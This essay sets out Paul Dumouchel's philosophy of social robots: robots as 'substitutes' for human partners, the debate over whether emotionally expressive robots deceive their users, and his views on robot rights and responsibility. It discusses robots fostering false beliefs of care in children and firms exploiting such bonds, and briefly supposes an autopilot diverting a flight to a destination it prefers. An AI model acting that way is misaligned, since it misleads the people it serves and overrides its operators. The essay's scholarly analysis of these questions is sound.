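# Paul Dumouchel on the moral and social status of robots

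## Who Dumouchel is and what he means by a "substitute"

Paul Dumouchel is a Canadian philosopher who works on politics, science and the emotions. With the philosopher Luisa Damiano he wrote *Living with Robots*, which came out in French in 2016 and in English in 2017. The book is about social robots, physical machines that engineers build to interact with people through social signals such as gesture, voice and displayed emotion. Underlying much of the debate about these robots is the question of whether the standing of a machine that keeps a person company depends on what it is or on what it does in the relationship.

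"Standing" here means moral status, which a being has when others owe it something for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a bicycle does not, because smashing a bicycle wrongs at most its owner. Philosophers also distinguish moral agents, whom others can hold responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can wrong. A healthy adult is both, while a baby is only a patient.

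The most familiar way to decide who has moral status is the properties approach, which looks at what a being is like in itself, such as whether it is conscious or can suffer. DeLancey (2018) reasons this way in *Living with Robots*, a hostile review that shares the book's title, and holds that only sentient or living beings deserve moral respect. His example is Stacey, a computer program that phones him every day to sell him holidays, pretends to have dropped the phone and gives a small apologetic laugh. Stacey feels nothing, so deleting every copy would do it no harm. The other approach starts from how people relate to the machine. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter on the ethics of these robots, describes both approaches. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have built a theory of moral status on relations. Dumouchel also starts from relations, but he thinks the debate about robot rights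 is meaningless. He and Damiano wanted first to explain what kind of machine could take part in a relation at all.

### The route to robots

Dumouchel began his career studying violence and turned to robots late. The French theorist René Girard held that people learn what to want by copying each other's desires, that this makes them rivals for the same things, and that societies have contained the resulting violence by turning it on a single victim. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas in *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (2025) that he valued Girard less for these theses than for changing the starting point. Girard began with people already entangled and asked how they come to be distinct, instead of beginning with separate individuals and asking how they combine. Dumouchel was also drawn to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English political philosopher, whom he saw as one of the few who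 had really grappled with violence.

Dumouchel had a related interest in self-organisation, the way order can arise from many interactions without anybody planning it. In *Le grand entretien avec Paul Dumouchel*, Gilbert, Heritier and Vignon (2022) trace this interest to a conference he organised at Cerisy in 1981. In his 1995 book on the emotions, he applied the same way of thinking to psychology, arguing that anger is a relation between people rather than a property of one of them.

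That book led Dumouchel to study robots. Around 2007, while teaching in Kyoto, he noticed that roboticists had begun to build faces that mimicked human expressions. Damiano had applied to work with him on empathy as a postdoctoral researcher. A government grant required a slightly different topic from hers, so they coined the phrase "artificial empathy" and won the grant. For nearly two years they visited robotics laboratories across Japan almost every month. The machines often failed to work on the day of the visit. They also met engineers who cited psychological theories of emotion that Dumouchel thought contradicted what they were building. The engineers did not much mind, because they cared about whether the machine worked with people.

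### The four features

Dumouchel and Damiano call a social robot a "substitute" if it can stand in for a human partner in a relation without being a copy of a human. DeLancey finds four features in their description: a substitute has no single purpose, is there for people to notice, has some autonomy, and has some authority. In *Vivere con i robot*, a review of the Italian translation, Simonetti (2020) lists three because she treats autonomy as part of the ability to break off a task.

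One of DeLancey's examples is a robot nurse's aide. Suppose it brings an old man his evening tablets and finds him in tears. A dispenser on wheels would deliver the tablets and move on, but the aide has to stay with him, perhaps fetch somebody, and return to the tablets later. Nobody could list in advance everything the aide is for. The book's reason, according to Simonetti, is that social life has no particular aim beyond itself, and people in company keep interrupting what they are doing to readjust to whoever is there. Many technical objects narrow this open-ended capacity to coordinate, but Dumouchel and Damiano write, in a passage quoted by Gilbert and colleagues, that substitutes are meant to join in it and imitate it.

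The idea comes partly from robotics laboratories. Takanori Shibata created Paro, a robot baby seal used in hospitals and with elderly people as an alternative to pet therapy. When asked about his next project, he said he wanted to make a robot with no purpose. According to Dumouchel, Shibata wanted a machine that could serve any purpose through social interaction, unlike a coffee maker, which serves only one.

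The old man must also notice the aide and feel that it has noticed him. Most good tools don't have this kind of presence. People stop noticing a toaster while it toasts, and a smartphone draws its user's attention out of the room and into a virtual space. A substitute occupies a place in the room and engages with the people there. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, call this "social presence" and say engineers aim to make it credible enough for people to enter comfortable and possibly long relations with the machine. Simonetti adds that the presence has to be the robot's own, which would seem to exclude a screen on wheels through which a distant doctor speaks.

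A substitute also needs some autonomy. Hospital wards are full of interruptions, and Baron, in *Living with Robots by Paul Dumouchel & Luisa Damiano*, explains that a social agent soon has trouble coordinating with people if it cannot adapt when someone interrupts its work or behaves strangely near it. A substitute must also take the initiative. The Philosophers' Magazine's review, *Living with Robots*, contrasts substitutes with automatic door-openers, which react predictably when something triggers them. A substitute has to be more like a partner in conversation, following for a while and then taking the lead, so the aide might speak to the old man before he speaks to it. Its autonomy is still only partial. Dumouchel told Gilbert and colleagues that people do not want fully autonomous machines, and gave the example of an autopilot that decides to divert a flight to a destination it prefers.

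Lastly, if the man tries to climb out of bed with a drip in his arm, the aide must be able to tell him to lie down, and he must take this as an instruction. Baron mentions a robot receptionist that asks visitors to wait and a robot child-minder that tells a boy to stop what he is doing. If the boy thinks the machine is just reciting a script, he will treat the order as only a suggestion. A measuring instrument such as a thermometer has a weaker kind of authority, because a nurse believes its reading without taking orders from it.

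Authority is the hardest of the features to reconcile with what Dumouchel has said since. In the 2022 interview he called the robot a simple machine that moves only because a program commands it, and said people should get into the habit of realising that it is not really looking at them. A patient with that habit would have less reason to lie down when the robot aide told them to. Perhaps the aide's authority could come from the hospital, as it does for a stranger in uniform, but then it would hardly be the aide's own.

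A toaster meets none of the criteria for a substitute. A robot that welds car bodies is a better test, because it is large, hard to overlook and possibly intelligent. Baron allows that robots which are simply tools may use artificial intelligence to discover ways of working that their programmers had not imagined, so intelligence does not distinguish substitutes from tools. The welding robot remains a tool because it is present to nobody. It pursues a task set by somebody else, and would go on welding if the worker beside it burst into tears.

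Few existing machines do much better. Paro responds to its name and to stroking, and does nothing when left alone. It has presence but gives no instructions, and Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that it is close to being a glorified teddy bear. He also said that over the previous ten to fifteen years the field had turned away from artificial companions towards devices that meet immediate needs. The term "substitute" therefore mostly describes a goal. Dumouchel and Damiano allow for this by writing of "potential substitutes".

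### Standing in, replacing and competing

Dumouchel and Damiano use "substitute" to mean something narrower than replacement. A substitute is roughly like a supply teacher, who takes the class while the regular teacher is ill but doesn't take over the post, and who isn't expected to look or teach like the regular teacher. Similarly, the robot aide can sit at the bedside at three in the morning while the nurse keeps her job and her patient. The name is easy to misunderstand. Simonetti explains it by saying that these robots take the place of a human or animal, and DeLancey calls it apt, though not as praise.

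In *Artificial Empathy*, Damiano and Dumouchel list robots that help teach children with special needs, help elderly people stay independent and coach patients through rehabilitation. They write that designers typically intend such robots to support human operators rather than replace them. A substitute also does not have to be a perfect replica of a human being. Dumouchel sees no good practical or economic reason to build such a replica, and suspects that the wish to do so is "metaphysical".

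This describes what designers intend. A hospital could still buy ten robotic aides and dismiss ten nurses without any change to the machines. Damiano and Dumouchel report that researchers are exploring whether to entrust robots with more socially significant roles.

This danger helps explain Dumouchel and Damiano's remark in the French edition that substitutes can be rivals or allies, as other people can, and are inevitably both. Something that can do a person's part in a relationship can help the person or replace them, and the better it is at helping, the better it would be at replacing them. For example, a daughter may be grateful that a robot calms her father, then find that he asks for the robot first.

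Gilbert and colleagues see Girard's influence in this passage, since Girard thought that people clash less with those who differ from them than with those who share their desires. Dumouchel accepts the connection only up to a point, because imitation in Girard's sense means taking an interest in what interests the other, and robots are interested only in what people tell them to be interested in. He compares our mimetic relations with robots to our relations with advertising. Both can be intense, but neither robots nor advertisements want anything, so the robot competing with the daughter for her place does not want that place.

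Western fiction has usually imagined the competition differently. The word "robot" entered the language with *R.U.R.*, a play that Karel Čapek wrote in 1920, in which artificial workers grow more and more like humans and finally rebel. Dumouchel and Damiano see these robots as a remnant of a hierarchy whose masters regard those beneath them as another species, human only in appearance, which makes the revolt a slave revolt. Simonetti takes up a related argument from the book, that masters have never controlled slaves as securely as they control machines because a slave can always stop in the middle of a task and do something else. A substitute needs this same ability, so engineers who built one and kept it as a slave would recreate the problem in Čapek's play.

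The book's alternative comes from Japanese manga such as *Astro Boy*, in which robots are individuals with a maker, often a father, and help the hero to grow up. In *The Matrix* or *Terminator*, the enemy is "the system", which nobody in particular created. Social robotics has adopted the Japanese picture, at least as an ambition. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, define social robots as machines designed to function as "social partners". Robots have not yet met this ambition in practice. "We want technical slaves", Dumouchel said in 2022, and he suggested that this may be one reason why nobody has learned to build anything else.

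### Social agents and invisible algorithms

The book's main political claim also rests on the contrast between an individual and a system. Dumouchel and Damiano distinguish two types of autonomous agent. Social agents, whether natural or artificial, are those "for whom ethical and political questions arise". The second type, which raises such questions for us, consists of "invisible algorithms distributed within complex systems" that choose by themselves what they have to do.

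Dumouchel's example of a system without a body in one place is the cash machine. The customer uses a screen, but the system that pays out the money also includes cables, an electrical grid and the people who refill the machine. It cannot detect whether the customer is withdrawing money freely or under threat. The robot aide at the bedside, by contrast, has a particular man in front of it and must respond to him, for example by insisting that he take his tablets or by waiting an hour. In that sense an ethical question arises for it. This is not enough to make the aide a moral agent, because a machine can face a choice between better and worse options without being accountable for the one it takes.

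Paro also deals with only a few people at a time, in one building, while a search engine or ChatGPT deals with millions at once. Dumouchel argues that this scale concentrates knowledge and power in the companies that own such systems, and he is surprised that so few people seem to notice. If he is right, stories about rebellious androids make the public worry about the wrong machines.

DeLancey's Stacey doesn't fit the division well. It is visible to the people it deals with, since it speaks to one person, gives itself a name and does the work of a human saleswoman, but it has no body, and any number of copies can run at the same time. By robots, Dumouchel means three-dimensional objects that move in physical space and can change their surroundings. For him, then, Stacey is not a substitute, and he could share DeLancey's dislike of it without giving up anything in the book. But this reply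 also excludes a program that kept someone company by telephone for years, however much it did in the relation. That is a problem because the account was supposed to begin with what a machine does, and having a body seems to be a fact about what it is. Dumouchel's best answer is that a body matters for the sake of the relation, because a system that is everywhere at once cannot be present to a person as a robot in the same room can.

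## Whether a robot that shows emotion deceives people

A robot that keeps a frightened patient company has to look concerned, though as far as anyone can tell it isn't concerned about anything. Dumouchel agrees with many critics that robots have no emotions, but he rejects their conclusion that such a robot deceives the people it comforts.

### The charge

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, is among the most prominent of these critics. In a passage that Damiano and Dumouchel quote in their 2018 article, she allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". She argues that social robots appear to have inner states and press our "Darwinian buttons", so that a child wants to nurture the machine and an old person remembers earlier loves. Turkle (2014) adds in *Robot Companions*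 that human love and friendship depend on having a body, growing up dependent on others, losing people and knowing about death, and that a machine has had none of these experiences. She accepts robots that reach high shelves but objects to robots as confidants, which offer companionship "without the demands of friendship".

Children are the most worrying case. Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, collect evidence that children readily believe they have a relationship with a robot. Melanie, aged ten, took home a robotic doll for several weeks and told a researcher that it had become more outgoing because it now "really knows me". When Kismet, a robot at MIT, failed to answer other children, they said it was deaf, shy or asleep. Their view of it hardly seemed to change after researchers showed them how it worked.

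The Sharkeys think a robot's illusion of emotion becomes "harmful deceit" when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overrate the machine. They don't object to pretence as such. A child who makes a teddy bear talk controls the game and knows that it is one. A puppet goes limp when the puppeteer leaves, but a robot goes on acting when the child is alone with it, so she has less reason to see it as pretend. They worry most about small children left largely in a robot's care. A good carer works out why a child is crying and responds differently to a lost toy and to abuse, whereas a robot that merely classifies the expression may respond promptly but wrongly. They infer from research on attachment that such a child would at best form an insecure bond, though nobody could ethically test this by experiment.

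Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception needs no intention, so a robot can deceive people even if roboticists never meant it to. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat, but it has the markings of the monarch, which birds avoid. Some people with dementia take a therapy doll for a real baby and give up their bed to it, though the manufacturer designed it as a toy. For the Sharkeys, a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe falsely that it cares about them. Whether the deception is wrong then depends on the harm it does.

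### The jigsaw and the car

Dumouchel wrote the part of the 2018 article that answers the charge of deception. He begins with anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that aren't human. Critics treat it as a false belief, which is harmless when a woman says the weather doesn't want her to go shopping but dangerous when a child thinks a robot loves him. Dumouchel thinks anthropomorphism need not involve such a belief.

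Suppose a man lends a friend his jigsaw and says, "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!" He is warning his friend to use a gentle hand and suggesting that the friend's work is more at risk than the saw. He doesn't mean that the saw has moods. Dumouchel denies even that the remark is a metaphor, because no literal sentence would serve the same purpose. The owner could list every circumstance in which the saw jumps, with a precaution for each, but the more detailed the list became, the more it would control the friend as instructions control a machine. The remark lets the friend work out for himself how to be careful, so it also expresses trust.

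Similarly, a driver who shouts that her car is breaking down on purpose doesn't think it hates her. While the car worked, she could explain what it did by her own purposes. Now its behaviour depends partly on the car itself, and her best model for something like that is another person. Dumouchel says that breaking down "agentifies" the car. For him, treating a thing as an agent is a way of coordinating with something that acts on its own. Very young infants can coordinate with other people in this way without attributing beliefs to anyone.

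These examples work partly because the owner who makes the remark and the friend who hears it both know that a jigsaw has no moods. A social robot, however, often makes such remarks about itself. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) discusses a cleaning robot that asked people to move by calling itself "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job". Like the jigsaw remark, this serves a practical purpose, but the framework counts it as deceptive because the robot claims to be like a human, implies a deeper inner state and does nothing to correct the impression. Dumouchel could reply that people can step aside without believing anything about the robot's hardships. Some surely do, but a small child might believe what the robot says.

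One study that the Sharkeys cite gives Dumouchel some support. Kahn and colleagues gave preschool children a stuffed dog and AIBO, Sony's robot dog. About two-thirds of the children credited AIBO with mental states, and they said much the same about the stuffed dog. Yet they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They were also warier of AIBO and more willing to interact with it as a partner. The Sharkeys take this to mean that children's behaviour is a better guide than their words. But the result is also what Dumouchel would expect, since the children treated the robot as an agent without stating any special belief about it.

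Dumouchel concedes that in many cases people who treat a thing as an agent will go on to form beliefs about its mental states, "which may or may not be true". He argues, however, that the interaction neither starts from such beliefs nor depends on them. This answers the claim that a social robot can work only by fooling people, but not the Sharkeys' 2021 argument, which requires only that some users end up with a false belief.

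### Emotion as coordination

Dumouchel also disputes the critics' idea of what an emotion is. He traces Turkle's contrast between thinking and feeling back to Descartes. On the Cartesian view, an emotion arises in the body and the person who has it experiences it directly, so it is always genuine. People then express emotions to others through their faces and voices, and these expressions may be true or false. On this view, a robot's expressions can only be false, because it has no inner emotion to express.

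Dumouchel rejects this picture for people as well as for robots. He describes emotion as affective coordination, a continuous process in which people's expressions shape each other's dispositions to act. As he told Huby and Ervas, whether he likes somebody depends partly on whether she likes him, which depends in turn on whether he likes her. They work this out through tone, posture and gesture, mostly without noticing. In their 2020 article, Damiano and Dumouchel contrast this with game theory, which studies how agents with overlapping interests coordinate their actions but leaves out the question "who do you want to play with?", which people settle through affective coordination. Expression therefore comes before emotion, since what people call an emotion is a moment that stands out in the process, perhaps because the relation has stabilised or suddenly reversed.

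Some roboticists already design machines in a way that fits this theory. Earlier projects either tried to give robots an internal emotional system like an animal's, which proved extremely difficult, or gave them only expressive faces and movements, which people didn't find credible for long. Designers of the "affective loop" focus on the exchange between robot and person. The robot detects signs of the person's mood and adjusts its expression, the person reacts, and the robot adjusts again, so that the person gradually becomes more involved. The robot's expression helps to produce the person's next feeling, even if it doesn't correspond to any internal state of the robot. Dumouchel concludes that the loop doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. He and Damiano accept that present exchanges are narrow and rigid, and that the machines are "sophisticated dolls". They still call the relation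 authentic, because the robot takes part in the kind of process in which, on their theory, emotions arise.

In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) tested something close to an affective loop. Forty-two university students talked with NAO, a small humanoid robot, for 15 to 20 minutes about sleep, caffeine and studying. For 27 of them, software transcribed what the student said, classified the emotion in the words and selected a prepared reply to match. The other 15 heard a neutral script. Students in the matched group attributed significantly more mental states to the robot and found it more empathetic. However, they didn't speak more emotionally or reveal more about themselves, and the robot was no better at changing their views on sleep and caffeine.

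The result is awkward for Dumouchel's view that people can coordinate with a robot without attributing a mind to it, because these students attributed more of a mind to the robot while their way of talking stayed the same. But the groups were small and uneven, and the robot detected emotion only from transcribed words, which made the emotional exchange rather limited. Students who answered that NAO can feel happy may also have been speaking loosely, as people do when they call a saw temperamental, rather than expressing a settled conviction. The study offers little support to critics who fear manipulation, at least for one short conversation.

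### Fear in a flood and a false smile

If emotion is a relation between agents, it is hard to see how anyone could feel an emotion alone. DeLancey points out that he could be terrified by a flood, or delighted to find a shiny rock on the beach, while far from other people. He also imagines observing two men, each alone and unaware of him. Tom is angry and Steve is happy, so DeLancey would deal with them differently. He argues that emotions help people coordinate because each person's emotion is already inside him.

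Damiano and Dumouchel give their best answer in the 2020 article, where they compare being sad to being taller than someone. John is taller than Louise only in relation to her, but he doesn't stop being taller when she leaves the room. They add that another person need not be the cause or target of an emotion, so Tom can be angry in an empty house as long as his anger belongs to his dealings with other people. But the comparison also helps DeLancey. John is taller than Louise because each of them has a height, and each would have it even if the other did not exist. If emotions are like this, affection between two parties depends on something in each of them, and the critics can ask what that is in the robot.

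Terror at a flood is harder to fit into Damiano and Dumouchel's definition of emotion. They accept that the definition doesn't match everyday usage and that it excludes some of what people call emotions. They see this as a strength, by analogy with physics, where everyday intuitions are a poor guide. That may be right for a science of emotion, but Turkle was using the word in its everyday sense. A woman who wonders whether her robot loves her wants to know whether it feels anything for her, and a new definition of emotion doesn't answer that question.

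Dumouchel and Damiano wrote in the book that nobody seemed to have asked why the inner side of an emotion should be true and the outer side false. DeLancey replies that literature has always asked this. He also objects that everyone has feigned an emotion, and that we even pay some people to do it. Dumouchel has a better answer to this objection than the review suggests. He had argued in earlier work that "sincerity is consistency", which would make a smile false when it doesn't fit how the person later behaves. For example, a salesman's warmth is false if it vanishes when the customer says no. DeLancey says that people recognise feigning partly by comparing it with what the person does at other times. Even his example of Stacey, a telephone saleswoman, fails this test, because nobody who was sorry about dropping the phone would drop it again every day.

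But testing for consistency exposes only those pretenders who slip. A fortune-hunter who kept up an affectionate manner until his death would count as sincere, and so would a robot whose software never let its warmth lapse. Engineers can build consistency into a machine much more easily than affection.

### What Dumouchel concedes

In the 2025 interview with Huby and Ervas, Dumouchel said that robots don't have emotions. Engineers can program robots to simulate empathy, he said, but the robots don't experience it, and they don't get angry. He also explained that he and Damiano use "artificial empathy" to mean a research process for studying how people relate to robots and what ethical questions follow, not a quality of the machine.

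Much of this fits the coordination view. Dumouchel said in the same interview that emotions as psychologists commonly define them, as private states with a beginning and an end, don't exist in humans either. Engineers can program a robot's reactions but not an emotion, because an emotion takes shape between the parties as they interact. In the 2020 article, Dumouchel had already answered "probably not" when asking whether machines can have emotions in the usual sense, but said that robots can coordinate affectively with people. So his defence of social robots never depended on their having feelings.

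Still, he doesn't treat robots and humans alike. If nobody has emotions as private states, it is odd to say that robots, unlike humans, don't have conflicting ones. "Simulate" and "experience" also belong to the critics' vocabulary, which the 2018 article had tried to abandon. He seems to accept the critics' premise that the robot feels nothing but deny that this makes it a cheat. The position is coherent, but it implies that a child who believes her robot cares for her is mistaken, which Dumouchel doesn't discuss.

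Attachment doesn't always depend on such a belief. Dumouchel says that people become attached to objects for many reasons, and that an elderly person may enjoy a robot because it is fun and new. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, found that attachment can outlast the novelty. Twenty families with children aged three to six had taken in a robot that helped with reading in 2021. When 19 of these families were interviewed four years later, 18 still had the robot. Some used it to play music, some kept it charged, and others treated it as a memento or passed it on with a kind of retirement ceremony. The children were now between seven and ten, an age at which many know that a robot is a machine but may still half believe, or pretend, that it is more. The interviews cannot show what the children believed at four, and the robot was a reading companion rather than the near-exclusive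 carer that the Sharkeys fear.

A company may also profit from a false belief. The Sharkeys warn that a firm could use a child's bond with a robot to sell her things, or could share what she confides in it, which doesn't happen with an ordinary teddy bear. DeLancey predicts robots that constantly praise their owners, which corporations will call customer service. He thinks people should point out that these machines don't have the emotions they fake, and he accuses Dumouchel and Damiano of ruling this objection out. Dumouchel says much the same in the interview, so the accusation is hard to sustain. He doesn't explain, however, when a company would have to tell its customers. His worries about corporate power concern search engines and chatbots, but a single child's internet-connected doll can also send what she tells it to its manufacturer.

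Dumouchel and Damiano prefer to judge robots case by case, an approach they call synthetic ethics, and they complain that critics who call social robots deceptive condemn them all alike. The complaint is fair to make about Turkle, who wants to keep such machines out of human relationships, but it doesn't apply to the Sharkeys, who accept robots in therapy and entertainment and object to deception only where it does harm. Anyone judging case by case would have to ask, as the Sharkeys do, what users believe about the robot and who gains from it.

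### Paro and the stick

In *Of Objects and Affect*, the danger Dumouchel (2017) sees in emotional robots is "pure sociality", a relation between two parties with no shared object or goal in the world. This danger has little to do with false belief. Most human relations rest on some object or pretext. Even a dog's bond with its owner includes things around them, such as a fly the dog watches or a stick it fetches. The robot seal Paro has no interests beyond its programmed interactions, so when a person strokes it, their relation involves nothing outside the two of them.

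Dumouchel finds few examples of pure sociality among humans apart from violence and passionate love. People obsessed with an enemy lose sight of everything else, and he thinks relations this intense can defeat themselves. This makes Paro's apparent success in care homes puzzling. His explanation is partly that social beings put their relations with one another ahead of their relations with objects, so a machine that offers only the relation can still hold their attention. Perhaps it also matters that residents often share Paro, which may itself be their shared object. Dumouchel notes that twenty people all trying to look after a dog would overwhelm it, but they would not overwhelm Paro.

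Turkle would probably share Dumouchel's unease about a companion that makes no demands, but they would want different changes. A more lifelike Paro would only strengthen the illusion, which is what Turkle fears. Dumouchel wants robots to have an objective they can pursue alongside people, as a robot does when it coaches a stroke patient through exercises. Since a substitute is supposed to have no single purpose, he says designers must find a balance between a machine that merely pursues a goal and a passive object. People would still choose the robot's objective, though. A robot that helped a lonely man plan his weekly shopping would share a goal with him, even if a supermarket had supplied it to sell him more.

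## Robot rights, responsibility and wrongs done to robots

A supermarket that lends robots to lonely customers gains some power over those customers, and Dumouchel thinks this matters far more than whether the robots have rights. He told Huby and Ervas that he finds discussions of robot rights "meaningless" and that they often help people avoid more pressing political problems. Yet in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019) he had treated the question as answerable, arguing that machines have no needs and therefore no rights. A year earlier, he and Damiano had published an article in which raping a robot counts as "the violation of an agent". It is not obvious that these views are consistent.

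### Why he calls the debate meaningless

Dumouchel distrusts much of modern ethics, including robot ethics. When he was a student, many philosophers doubted that moral claims could be knowledge. Emotivists, for example, held that calling something bad only expresses a dislike of it. A few decades later, institutions everywhere had ethics committees, and medicine, the environment and robotics each had its own field of ethics. Dumouchel complains that experts in these fields assume ethical knowledge is possible without having answered the old doubts. They then help to make decisions that he regards as political, sometimes shutting out people who should have a say.

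If a welfare office bought software to screen applicants, a committee might ask whether the software was fair. Dumouchel would ask what the people who made and bought it wanted, and how far they let applicants answer back or opt out. These details affect who has power over whom, though they may look technical. He makes a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system, as he describes it, corrected the plane's angle without sharing its information with the pilots or letting them override it. Designers can build machines that depend on a worker's skill or machines that make it unnecessary, and he calls this a political and economic choice.

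The problem is worse at scale, because a single program that reads every application applies one point of view to everybody. Ten officials who read applications will sometimes disagree, and a rejected applicant may find one who takes her side. Dumouchel contrasts the single program with Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which three mutants predict the future and don't always agree. He says a program can get better at what it already does, but in social matters the improvement is often a self-fulfilling prophecy, which makes the program even less responsive to people who contest its decisions.

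In the 2025 interview, Dumouchel said that ChatGPT gives all its users the same response. A chatbot's answers actually vary with the user and the occasion, but they still come from a model that one company trained and can change for everyone. Dumouchel exempts local robots such as Paro from his worry about concentrated power, but this may be right only for robots that work on their own. As *Robots and AI are not one moral category* points out, a robot may contain AI. A manufacturer that ran the same model in a hundred thousand bedside robots would have something like the reach of a search engine.

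Dumouchel would rather people asked what they want from machines. He told Gilbert and colleagues that this means deciding what place to give robots and humans, not choosing between them. A robot might make a good colleague, for instance, because we ask little of colleagues beyond their work. We put up with a colleague who is unpleasant to his wife, but would find that harder to accept in a friend. Dumouchel thinks friendship with today's robots is unlikely.

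None of this makes the question of robot rights meaningless, because a question can distract people from more important ones and still have an answer. At most, Dumouchel has shown that people spend too much time on robot rights. Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, think the question matters because it concerns how robots will enter existing social organisations, which sounds like the kind of politics Dumouchel wants. They mention a proposal in the European Parliament that robots might need to count as "electronic persons". If lawmakers made a delivery robot a legal person, its owner might try to blame the robot for an accident. Anyone worried about corporate power would have good reason to argue against such a law, and calling the subject meaningless is a poor way to do so.

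### Rights and needs

Dumouchel had in fact offered an argument in 2019, drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On his account, a right protects a need so central to someone that law and morality recognise it. A robotic lawnmower needs electricity only because somebody wants the grass cut, so a dead battery is a problem only for that person. The mower's designer decides what counts as success for it, whereas a tiger has to survive and reproduce regardless of what anyone wants from it.

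The 2022 interview helps to explain what the mower lacks. Dumouchel said that an embodied being is vulnerable, meaning that it is easy to break and that its fragility matters to it. A dull lecture, for example, concerns him because he would rather not be bored. He said that nobody knows how to make a machine with interests of its own.

Dumouchel therefore rejects robot rights, at least for now. He bases this on what machines are like in themselves, which is surprising for a philosopher who starts from relations. He doesn't rule out that people might one day have moral obligations to artificial agents, but an agent's actions and the world would first have to matter to it as an individual, so that it was an end in itself and not just a means. He calls this a minimal condition for being a moral patient and says it is probably not sufficient.

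Dumouchel's examples of beings that count for their own sake are a dog and an endangered species. The dog fits the condition well, but the species doesn't, because it has no single body, lives in many places at once, and it is hard to say what would matter to it apart from what matters to its members. If a species can still count for its own sake, Dumouchel needs some other reason to exclude a system spread across many computers. The system's lack of needs may be enough, but he would then have to explain in what sense a species has needs.

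### Who answers for what a machine does

Dumouchel's argument about responsibility begins with what he calls individual embodiment. Each person is one distinct body that acts from one place at a time and has a stake in what it knows. Someone who knows where a chair is, for example, wants to sit on it or avoid walking into it. Dumouchel can sell shares in London from his desk in Montreal, but only with the help of complex technical and social systems, and he cannot avoid acting where he is.

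Dumouchel thinks people can hold someone responsible only if they are a distinct individual who acted independently. Punishment also requires that the individual care about what happens. A fine works because the person fined would rather keep the money.

Most AI systems fail on both counts. Dumouchel calls the program inside such a system an "analytical agent" because people single it out as the part that decides, although it can do nothing without the rest of the system. The program that approves a withdrawal from a cash machine, for example, has no particular location and loses nothing if it pays the wrong person. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who decided to use the system. If a haulage company buys driverless lorries to save on wages and escape limits on driving hours, the company must answer for the harm the lorries do. He thinks this holds under civil law even when the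 company was not at fault.

A driverless lorry has a body and is in only one place at a time, but Dumouchel insists that autonomous vehicles are still analytical agents because they have no needs of their own. His argument therefore depends much more on whether an agent has a stake in what happens than on whether it has a body. The robot aide at the bedside would fail for the same reason, even though its body was part of what made it a possible substitute.

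A haulage company is an awkward case for Dumouchel because it has no body and operates in many places at once, yet courts fine it and the public blames it. He could reply that a fine works only because owners and managers feel it. But then the law could hold something responsible that is not individually embodied, as long as people have a stake in it.

Dumouchel says in a footnote that individual embodiment is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He thinks a moral agent must also be able to do wrong. A robot that follows the ethical rules in its program acts in conformity with morality, in Kant's terms, but it doesn't act morally, because it could not have done otherwise. A moral agent must also recognise a fair claim that existing rules don't cover, as the good Samaritan did when he helped a stranger.

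Dumouchel was describing the systems of 2019, and he said that their limits partly reflected what people wanted to build. Some of his description is now out of date. He wrote that nobody was interested in machines that criticise their users or refuse a task on moral grounds, but the AI agents of 2026 can do both, and they handle many situations for which nobody wrote a rule. His premise about responsibility has held up better. An agent that books flights or writes software can run in thousands of copies at once, and as far as anyone knows it has nothing of its own to lose when a task goes wrong, so fining it would be pointless.

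Driverless cars also led researchers to ask what moral rules a machine should follow. The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, presented people with dilemmas in which a car was bound to kill someone, and asked whom it should spare. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and drew conclusions from them about the rules vehicles should follow. In *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (2019), Dumouchel argues that the experiment has very little to do with ethics and is essentially a market survey of whether people will accept a dangerous technology. He also denies that letting automated systems make lethal "decisions" is radically new, since armies have long used landmines, which kill whoever steps on them without anybody choosing the victim.

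Dumouchel is right that counting preferences doesn't settle moral questions. If most people would rather a car hit an old man than a child, a manufacturer learns which car the public will tolerate, but not whether the old man has a weaker claim to live. Dumouchel wants more politics and fewer ethics committees, which might be a reason to welcome such a large survey, but respondents were asked whom to spare, not how fast such cars may drive in a town or who should pay when one kills somebody. Voters might reasonably care more about those decisions. Dumouchel's own suggestions for autonomous vehicles are political and legal.

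### Two robots, two verdicts

Dumouchel and Damiano's approach, synthetic ethics, relies on experiments rather than general verdicts. Researchers put people and robots together, study the moral habits that develop, and use what they learn to improve the robots. This raises ethical questions while engineers are still designing a robot, rather than afterwards, when critics can only apply existing rules. One such question is whether a robot can strengthen people's ties with each other rather than offer an escape from the difficulties of human company. Damiano (2023), in *Emotions in (Human-Robot) Relation*, describes the aim as finding out what kind of human flourishing can come from affective coordination with robots.

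Damiano and Dumouchel's 2018 article compares two projects that critics of deception would have to condemn alike, one of which is a robot that helps autistic children learn social skills. Kaspar, which a person or a computer partly controls, is one such robot. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that autistic children seem to interact more with Kaspar than with people, for reasons that aren't entirely clear, and that the sessions train them to become more social. In the article, Damiano explains that such a robot uses the child's readiness to treat things as agents to help with other parts of social coordination that work less well. Dumouchel accepts that the illusion of mutual care raises questions, but he gives more weight to the aim of making a vulnerable child more capable.

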